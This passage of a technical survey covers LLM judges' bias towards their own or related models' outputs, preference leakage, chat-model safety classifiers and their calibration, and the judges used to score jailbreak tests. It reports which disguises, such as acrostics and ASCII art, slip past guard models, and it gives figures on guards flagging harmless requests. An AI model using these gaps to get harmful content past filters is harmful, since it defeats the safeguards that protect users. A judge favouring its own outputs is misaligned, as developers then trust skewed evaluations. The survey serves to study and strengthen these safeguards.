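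This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't proof. Models they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. The study also didn't measure quality directly, so a model may have preferred its own summaries because they were better. The indirect evidence that quality isn't the full explanation is that two models' rates of preferring their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary on 70% of pairs and GPT-3.5 prefers its own on 60% of the same pairs, they can't both be right every time.

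Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that got a question wrong may favor its own answer because it is also bad at judging answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better than the rival's, and the other model's wrong answer a 36% chance, only the four-point difference counts as self-preference.

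| Judge | Task | Preference for own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN news summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On the summaries from the 2024 study, the effect changed sign. Each of those tests used 59 to 173 summaries, with GPT-5 deciding which were worse, and none examined the link between recognition and preference. On MMLU, where an answer key determines which answers are correct, some large open models still clearly favoured their own wrong answers.

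Other recent work also finds that quality explains much of the apparent bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections above others' by the largest margin of any judge, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two of the ten judges, which barely distinguished good selections from bad, the other eight showed no positive self-preference. A second analysis that kept all ten found no significant self-preference either.

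### Preference for the judge's family

A judge might favour other models in its family as well as itself, and comparing its own answer with one from a model in the same family would hide this. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight families with 9,312 judgments. Each model judged only other models' text, including text from one model in its own family.

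Awuni and colleagues measured self-preference by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. A judge's support for a model's answers is the share of comparisons they win, with a tie counting as half. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for other answers mixes self-preference with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen looks very biased, at 16 points, and Yi looks unbiased, but all the judges liked Qwen's answers, and Yi's were the weakest.

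| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

All four families received a boost from their own judge, and controlling for human verdicts on quality didn't reduce it. Familiarity may explain part of the boost. The judges gave each token of their own family's text a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other text. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictable text causes the preference.

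In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families. The study can't show which result was right. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

### Preference leakage

A model can also resemble a judge because it learned from the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the title term for the inflated scores a model receives when its training data came from a model related to the judge.

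In one experiment, researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two base models, the students, on each set of answers, and the teachers judged the students against each other. A student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two teachers in the pair. If its own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The final score is the average for the two students in a pair.

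For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero result could mean either that those teachers didn't favour their own students, or that they had such similar preferences that each rated the other's student just as highly.

Li and colleagues varied the training for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

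| How the student is related to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Trained on answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Trained on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Trained on answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| Trained by DPO on the judge's choices between answers | 5.2% |
| Shown a few of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

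The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so their bias towards those answers doesn't seem to depend on recognition. However, a small text classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Self-preference matters for open models because many of them learn from proprietary ones. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies and then graded by GPT-4, so part of its score may reflect a shared style. AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with a GPT-4 judge, ranked the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than human voters on the Arena did. This is weak evidence because the two leaderboards also use different questions. Olmo 3 learned from both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, so GPT and Qwen models are poor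 choices as independent judges of it.

Users often can't avoid judges related to the models they evaluate, because many developers don't disclose their training data. Human labels can also help in these cases. On pairs that people had already judged, Li and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a model trained on GPT output with how often it wrongly preferred the opponent. The difference was 17.8 points. It was 18.3 after they changed the prompt, but fell to 7.3 when they adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples.

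## Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard: chat models as safety classifiers

A content filter has a narrower job than a judge of answer quality, since it only decides whether a message breaks a written policy. But it may have to check every message a service handles, so speed and cost matter more. Developers have turned chat models into filters in two main ways. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was trained on labelled examples and gives a one-word verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) reads whatever policy the user supplies and reasons about it before answering.

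### Llama Guard's prompt and score

Online services already had moderation tools in 2023, but Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that those tools enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot replies. They trained Llama 2 7B on prompts with four parts:

- the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's
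- the policy, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed
- the conversation
- the output format, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe text, the codes of the violated categories on the second

In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe under category O3, criminal planning. The same model checks both the question and the reply, and only the wording of the task changes.

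"Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first output token can be used as a score, like the Yes/No score described for ShieldGemma. To score one type of harm, the user lists only that category in the prompt and uses the probability of the same token.

In practice, the two tasks are not fully separate, because the verdict on a reply depends partly on the request. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, replaced chatbot replies with a blank space, which can't break any policy. On average, Llama Guard gave these blanks a 62% probability of being safe after a harmless request, but only 29% after a harmful one. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 63% and 16%. This dependence could lead the model to flag a good refusal of a harmful request.

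### Training on 14,000 examples

Inan and colleagues took opening requests from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had an internal Llama model reply to them, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team labelled each request and each reply as safe or unsafe and gave it a category. This produced 13,997 examples, three quarters of them for training. The examples were spread unevenly across categories, with 3,915 requests about criminal planning and 89 about suicide or self-harm.

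The researchers also altered some examples so that the model would learn to follow the policy in its prompt. In some, they removed random categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every violated category and changed the label to "safe". A request for burglary tips, for example, is safe under a policy that covers only drugs and weapons. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise that O3 means crime.

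They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall at all thresholds in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of harmful items in the data.

| Classifier | Llama Guard's own test (requests) | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
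| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective, a tool for online comments | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

OpenAI's set has 1,680 texts labelled under the company's own categories. ToxicChat has about 10,000 samples from real conversations with Vicuna, and a sample is labelled toxic only if a majority of the human annotators judge it toxic.

The first column favours Llama Guard, because the test examples share a source and a policy with its training examples. The other two columns are better evidence, because Llama Guard was not trained on either dataset. It almost matched OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's data and did best on ToxicChat.

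Training also gave different results from prompting alone. On Llama Guard's own test of requests, GPT-4, which was only prompted, caught 94.7% of the unsafe ones, but only 71.7% of those it flagged were unsafe. Llama Guard caught 86.4%, and 88.0% of those it flagged were unsafe. Llama 2 7B without the extra training couldn't produce usable verdicts.

### Changing the categories

Replacing the categories in the prompt did not reduce Llama Guard's accuracy on OpenAI's data. It scored 0.837 with its original six categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, higher than the score of OpenAI's own tool.

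These scores measure only how well the model separates harmful texts from harmless ones. It did worse when it also had to name the right category, partly because its training did not cover some of OpenAI's distinctions, such as the one between hate and hate that calls for violence. The new categories raised its score by only 0.010, so the model may have relied mostly on the idea of harm it had learned in training.

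A user with labelled examples can instead train Llama Guard further. Llama Guard trained on 20% of ToxicChat's training data performed about as well as plain Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

### Later versions

Meta rebuilt Llama Guard on each new generation of its models. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, Llama Guard 2 uses Llama 3 8B, and Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. According to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters, derives from Llama 4 Scout and checks both images and text. *TRACE* lists none of the versions as supporting custom categories, although Inan and colleagues presented that support as one of the main benefits of the original Llama Guard.

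Llama Guard 4, the newest version, is not clearly the best. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.873 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.794 for Llama Guard 4 on OpenAI's moderation set. On ToxicChat, the scores were 0.579 and 0.560. The 2023 scores are not directly comparable, because Inan and colleagues put each dataset's own categories in the prompt.

### A policy supplied at the time of use

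OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier infers the rules it enforces from labelled examples, so when the rules change, someone has to collect new labels and retrain it. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input along with the text to be classified, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and start using it immediately.

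OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models. They come without a default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, so their test scores depend partly on the policy the testers wrote.

The training method comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI gave a model policies and texts to label, and used reinforcement learning to reward it when its label matched that of human experts. For example, if the model reasons that a post merely complains about cheaters and labels it as allowed, it gets the reward only if the experts also allowed the post. Reasoning that tends to lead to the experts' label becomes more common, and nobody has to write sample reasoning for the model to copy.

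OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, and warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. Anyone who relies on the reasoning should check the rules it cites against that policy.

### Matching every label at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy. The model gets several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if it gives the right label under every one.

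| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Small error rates add up under this rule, so a model can score 46.3% while getting most individual labels right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were ten and errors were independent, a model that got 92.6% of individual labels right would score 0.926¹⁰, or 46%. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b would get 89.4% of individual labels right, so the 14-point gain from the extra training would amount to about three points of per-label accuracy.

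The larger safeguard model beat gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger proprietary model, by three points on the strict measure, and the smaller one practically tied with it. Both scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat. OpenAI supplied the policies and labels for the strict test, so the results may be less favourable with someone else's policies.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policy has about 16 separate rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest expresses similar rules in an invented framework with unfamiliar terms. A model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

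| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Kimi K2.6, a general open-weight model, did much better than the specialised gpt-oss-safeguard when both were given the whole policy. gpt-oss-safeguard improved greatly when it judged one rule at a time, so it seems to apply most individual rules correctly but miss how they interact. Part of the improvement came from the testers, who had already picked out the relevant context for each rule. Checking rules separately also takes about 29 calls per conversation for a policy with exceptions. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the labels, and human experts agreed with a little over 90% of a sample,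 so label errors lower every model's scores somewhat.

For a user of gpt-oss-safeguard, this is a good reason to keep policies short and to test exceptions separately.

### A fast filter in front of a slow one

OpenAI acknowledges two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

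The company's remedy for the cost is to use a small, fast classifier to select which texts go to the slow model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 filters, reports prices that suggest how much this can save. Checking a thousand requests cost about $0.08 with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, accessed through a commercial service, and about $0.0008 with the smallest Qwen3Guard, an open guard model run in large batches on a rented graphics processor.

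Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. The slow model catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones. At a high threshold, the fast filter passes 95% of harmful messages and 5% of safe ones to the slow model. At a low threshold, it passes 99% and 20%.

| Set-up | Messages sent to the slow model | Cost | Harmful messages missed | Safe messages blocked |
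|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model only | 1,000,000 | $80.00 | 1,000 | 4,950 |
| Fast filter, high threshold | 59,000 | $5.52 | 1,450 | about 250 |
| Fast filter, low threshold | 207,900 | $17.43 | 1,090 | 990 |

A harmful message that the fast filter lets through never reaches the slow model, so the filter needs high recall even if it raises many false alarms. The low threshold cuts the cost by 78% and misses 90 more harmful messages than the slow model alone. The high threshold saves another $12 but misses 360 more.

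The table assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. In practice, they will probably make mistakes on many of the same texts. The filter would then miss fewer messages that the slow model could have caught, but it would also remove fewer of the slow model's false alarms.

OpenAI makes high recall easier by giving its fast classifiers a simpler task. They pick out texts about topics such as biology or self-harm, and OpenAI then uses Safety Reasoner to decide what to do about them. In some cases, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and steps in if the content is found to be unsafe.

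### Other open guard models

Waibl and colleagues tested each filter on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and on a similar set of replies. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.19 |
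| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 0.3 | 94.6 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 92.7 | 0.7 | 92.8 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 0.29 |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline texts, which strict mode counts as harmful. If they count as safe, the larger version catches only 82.3% of harmful requests. Version 3.3 of Granite Guardian, IBM's family of guard models, can run with or without written reasoning.

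These results support OpenAI's point about trained classifiers. Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, and even its smallest version caught more harmful text than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has thirty times as many weights. But the test covers familiar types of harm, for which a custom policy brings little benefit. gpt-oss-120b, a general chat model, also did very well when asked only whether the text was harmful.

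The source of test data can distort such comparisons, just as a shared origin can distort a judge's scores. A Mistral model wrote some of the harmful requests, and in an early run another small Mistral model caught 97% of all harmful requests, far more than any other system. After the researchers had those requests paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

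The low false-alarm rates also depend on how clearly harmless the test requests were. Lek and colleagues used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 20% of them and a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian flagged 27%. Llama Guard 4, which missed the most harm in the table above, flagged only 7%.

Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, are harder to handle. Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful and harmless requests in the same ways. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly reacting to the disguise. General chat models usually struck a better balance between missed harmful requests and false alarms, though hardly any system could read requests drawn as ASCII art.

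YuFeng-XGuard (2026), built on Qwen3 and trained on 2.8 million examples, explains its verdicts and accepts custom categories. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that uses the internal signals of the chat model it protects instead of running a second model over the text. Outsiders can access those signals only in open-weight models.

### A test in Chinese

The labelled data for the first Llama Guard was all in English. OpenAI's multilingual results for gpt-oss-safeguard come from exam questions in 14 languages, which don't test whether the model can apply a policy in those languages.

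In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on Chinese text. They disguised 538 risky requests in 21 ways, such as role-play, code or hidden messages. Four chat models answered the disguised requests, and the guards had to decide which of the 35,508 replies were unsafe. The table gives results for five of the guards.

| Guard | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged |
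|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 63.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, borderline counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, borderline counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

PolyGuard was built for 17 languages. One version caught 94.3% of harmful replies with almost no false alarms in the English test by Waibl and colleagues, but on disguised Chinese requests, it flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones.

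The disguises caused most of the guards' errors. On the undisguised Chinese requests, most guards disagreed with the reference labels in less than 8% of cases. There is no English version of the same test, so it is unclear how much the use of Chinese contributed. All seven guards did worst with acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. When the request was to write an acrostic, the guards caught between 1% and 14% of the unsafe replies.

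Some of the misses are also disagreements about policy. Language models assigned most of the reference labels, and human experts checked samples. The labelling rules treat a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe, but the guards used their own standard prompts and had not been given this rule. In one case, a chatbot translated a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the translation safe, and the test counted this as an error, though many people would also call it safe.

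### Is a 90% score right 90% of the time?

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts given with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins. The first bin has 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, and 64 of them (80%) are right. The second has 20 verdicts with an average confidence of 60%, and 12 of them (60%) are right. The error is 0.8 · 0.15 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.12, or 12%.

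Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on public datasets. Llama Guard 3 had a lower average error than the first Llama Guard on requests (16.1% against 28.5%), but not on replies (24.0% against 22.7%). Two other guards had the lowest averages, one with 14.4% on requests and the other with 11.4% on replies. On one of the datasets, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, but were right less often than that confidence implied.

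A guard model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Newer guards still have this problem. Lek and colleagues measured a calibration error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard.

A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the difference d between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" by a constant T before computing the probability:

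p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

With d = 3, the probability is 95% when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. Changing T affects the confidence but not the verdict. Liu and colleagues chose T on one dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered Llama Guard's calibration error on requests only from 28.5% to 26.3% and left Llama Guard 3's unchanged. Before the adjustment, Llama Guard's calibration error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on a set of harmful requests, and a single value of T can't correct both.

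Lek and colleagues changed the training instead. Their LLaDA-Guard compares how well the text itself fits each label:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The model estimates these probabilities by hiding some of the words and predicting them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score therefore draws on words from the whole text, while an ordinary guard may give a confident verdict based on one alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 8.75%, and its F1 score about matched those of the best competitors.

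The probability a guard model reports is based on the assumption that half of all texts are harmful, so it is too high for a service where harmful texts are rarer. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, so a score of 90% means the odds that a text is harmful are 9 to 1. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful but the messages are otherwise similar, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, so only about 8% of messages with that score would be harmful.

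Reasoning can make the scores almost useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a 2026 study of guards for text and images, found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. When the guard was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless content, it lost about nine-tenths of its recall. A guard trained to output only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The study did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but that model also reasons before its verdict, so its users should check for the same problem.

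Calibration also determines how well a service can divide work between a guard and human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a rule under which the guard decides a case alone if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. Without special calibration training, the guard did well on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer than it did with that training, which would leave most of the work to reviewers.

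*CorrectGuard* (2026) adds a second model that estimates how likely a guard's verdict is to be right. On unfamiliar datasets, the estimates from even the best-calibrated pairing were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They still ranked verdicts well from least to most likely to be right, so a team that can review 500 messages a day could use them to choose the 500 with the most doubtful verdicts. To find out how often verdicts with estimates near 90% are right on its own service, the team would need people to label a random sample of those messages.

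## The HarmBench classifier and the scoring of safety tests

Developers test a chat model's safety by sending it harmful requests, often written as jailbreaks. The share of requests it complies with is called the attack success rate. A large test produces many thousands of replies, so another model usually judges whether each one complies. One of the best-known models for this job is an open-weight classifier from the HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

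For N prompts that all try to get the same harmful request answered, the rate is

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ c(xᵢ, y)

where y is the original request, xᵢ is the tested model's reply to prompt i, and c is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Any mistake the judge makes goes straight into the result. The judge's question is also narrower than a guard model's, because it has to decide whether the reply does what one particular request asked for.

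### How the classifier decides

Many earlier studies searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. With phrase matching, even the maximum reply length could change the success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed that length at 512 tokens.

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests in text and 110 that come with an image. For the 100 text requests for copyrighted material, a program checks whether the reply reproduces the original. For the others, a reply counts as a success if the model carried out the request or clearly tried to. Malicious code with bugs still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness, and an incompetent model would otherwise look safe.

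The HarmBench model card includes the classifier's prompt, which contains the original request, the reply and a few rules. The classifier must answer "yes" or "no". A reply doesn't count as a "yes" if it is vague or very short, or if it only discusses the request. If the request was for code, the reply must contain some. The prompt leaves out the disguised version of the request, so the classifier compares the reply with what the attacker wanted.

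Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifier by distillation from GPT-4, starting from Llama 2 13B Chat. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from 10 to 20 chat models and had both GPT-4 and the current classifier label them. They added the replies on which the two disagreed to the training data, then trained the original Llama model again on the full set. They chose the classifier over GPT-4 as the final judge because they wanted a smaller model that would not change over time.

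They then compared several judges with the majority of human labels on about 600 replies. The table shows the percentage of matching verdicts.

| Judge | Ordinary requests | Requests with added context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 71.1 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard | 68.4 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt from an earlier study | 89.8 | 85.5 | 88.4 |
| HarmBench classifier | 94.5 | 90.5 | 93.2 |

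The 93.2% is probably too favourable, because the researchers had already used the same replies to tune the GPT-4 prompts that produced the classifier's training labels. They had also selected the replies by the classifier's own verdicts, half positive and half negative, which affects the results of a later study.

A separate test used three kinds of unusual reply: harmful replies in an atypical form, harmless paragraphs on other subjects, and harmful answers to a different request. The HarmBench classifier labeled 93% to 98% of each kind correctly. Llama Guard did well on the harmless paragraphs but labeled only 51% of the harmful replies in an atypical form correctly.

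People who develop attacks often need a judge while they work, but an attack tuned against the official classifier could end up exploiting its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues therefore forbid such tuning and provide a second classifier, built on Mistral 7B, for use during development. They consider the two different enough to keep the official score valid. However, the second classifier shared 26 of the official classifier's 41 errors on the human-labelled replies. Its error rate was about 11%, so it would have shared only about five if the two made their mistakes independently. An attack tuned against the second classifier could therefore still exploit many of the official classifier's mistakes.

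The classifier has not changed since March 2024. The Center for AI Safety's download page, *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024), lists 155,000 downloads for it.

### StrongREJECT and useless replies

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measure how much a reply would help someone who wants to do harm. They had tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

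Their grader first writes out its reasoning. It then decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0. If the model doesn't refuse and its reply is rated 3 for specificity and 4 for being convincing, the rescaled ratings are 0.50 and 0.75, and the score is their average, 0.625. The HarmBench classifier would label the same reply either a full success or a failure. StrongREJECT's score still doesn't directly measure danger, since a detailed and plausible reply can be wrong.

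One version of the grader is a prompt for a general model such as GPT-4o mini. The other is an open-weight Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on about 15,000 replies graded by the first version. Souly and colleagues checked both against 1,361 replies that five people had scored. All scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each grader ranked the attacks from least to most effective.

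| Grader | Average excess over human score | Average error | Average error where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, Gemma 2B | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.90 |

Phrase matching greatly overstated the attacks' success and tended to rank the weaker attacks higher. The HarmBench classifier came close to StrongREJECT even though it can only answer yes or no. The average errors are low in large part because they include harmless replies, which are easy to score. On replies that people found at least partly harmful, the three better graders were off by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

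Souly and colleagues also explain why so many "successful" replies are useless. They applied 37 attacks to harmful requests for a model without safety training, which answers such requests even without an attack, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to make the answers worse.

### The same replies, four success rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small open-weight chat models on 596 of HarmBench's human-labelled replies, giving the chat models a short grading prompt. Gao reports each judge's precision and recall, which are enough to calculate the success rate it would have produced.

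Phi-3.5-mini correctly flagged 175 harmful replies, and its recall was 0.648, so people had labelled 175 / 0.648 = 270 of the 596 replies as harmful, or 45.3%. The HarmBench classifier caught 0.974 × 270 = 263 of them. Its precision was 0.835, so it must have flagged 263 / 0.835 = 315 replies in all, for a reported rate of 315 / 596, or 52.9%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful replies caught | All replies flagged | Reported success rate | Rate × precision |
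|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 263 | 315 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 175 | 216 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 47 | 50 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 16 | 18 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Human majority | – | – | 270 | 270 | 45.3% | – |

A paper that used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge could have described the tested models as fairly safe, while one that used the HarmBench classifier would have found that more than half of the attempts succeeded. Qwen has the best precision in the table, so a judge's high precision is not enough reason to trust the success rate it produces.

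Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. This brings the HarmBench classifier's figure to 44.1%, close to the 45.3% from human labels. But the correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, and it further lowers the other three judges' figures, which were already too low. Correcting for both kinds of error requires human labels for unflagged replies too, as in some social science work.

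The study uses only one dataset. Gao did not tune the chat models' prompts, so their low recall may come partly from the prompts' wording. All four judges ran in a compressed, 4-bit form. The compressed HarmBench classifier gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of replies, but the study has no such check for the chat models. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers had used these replies while building it.

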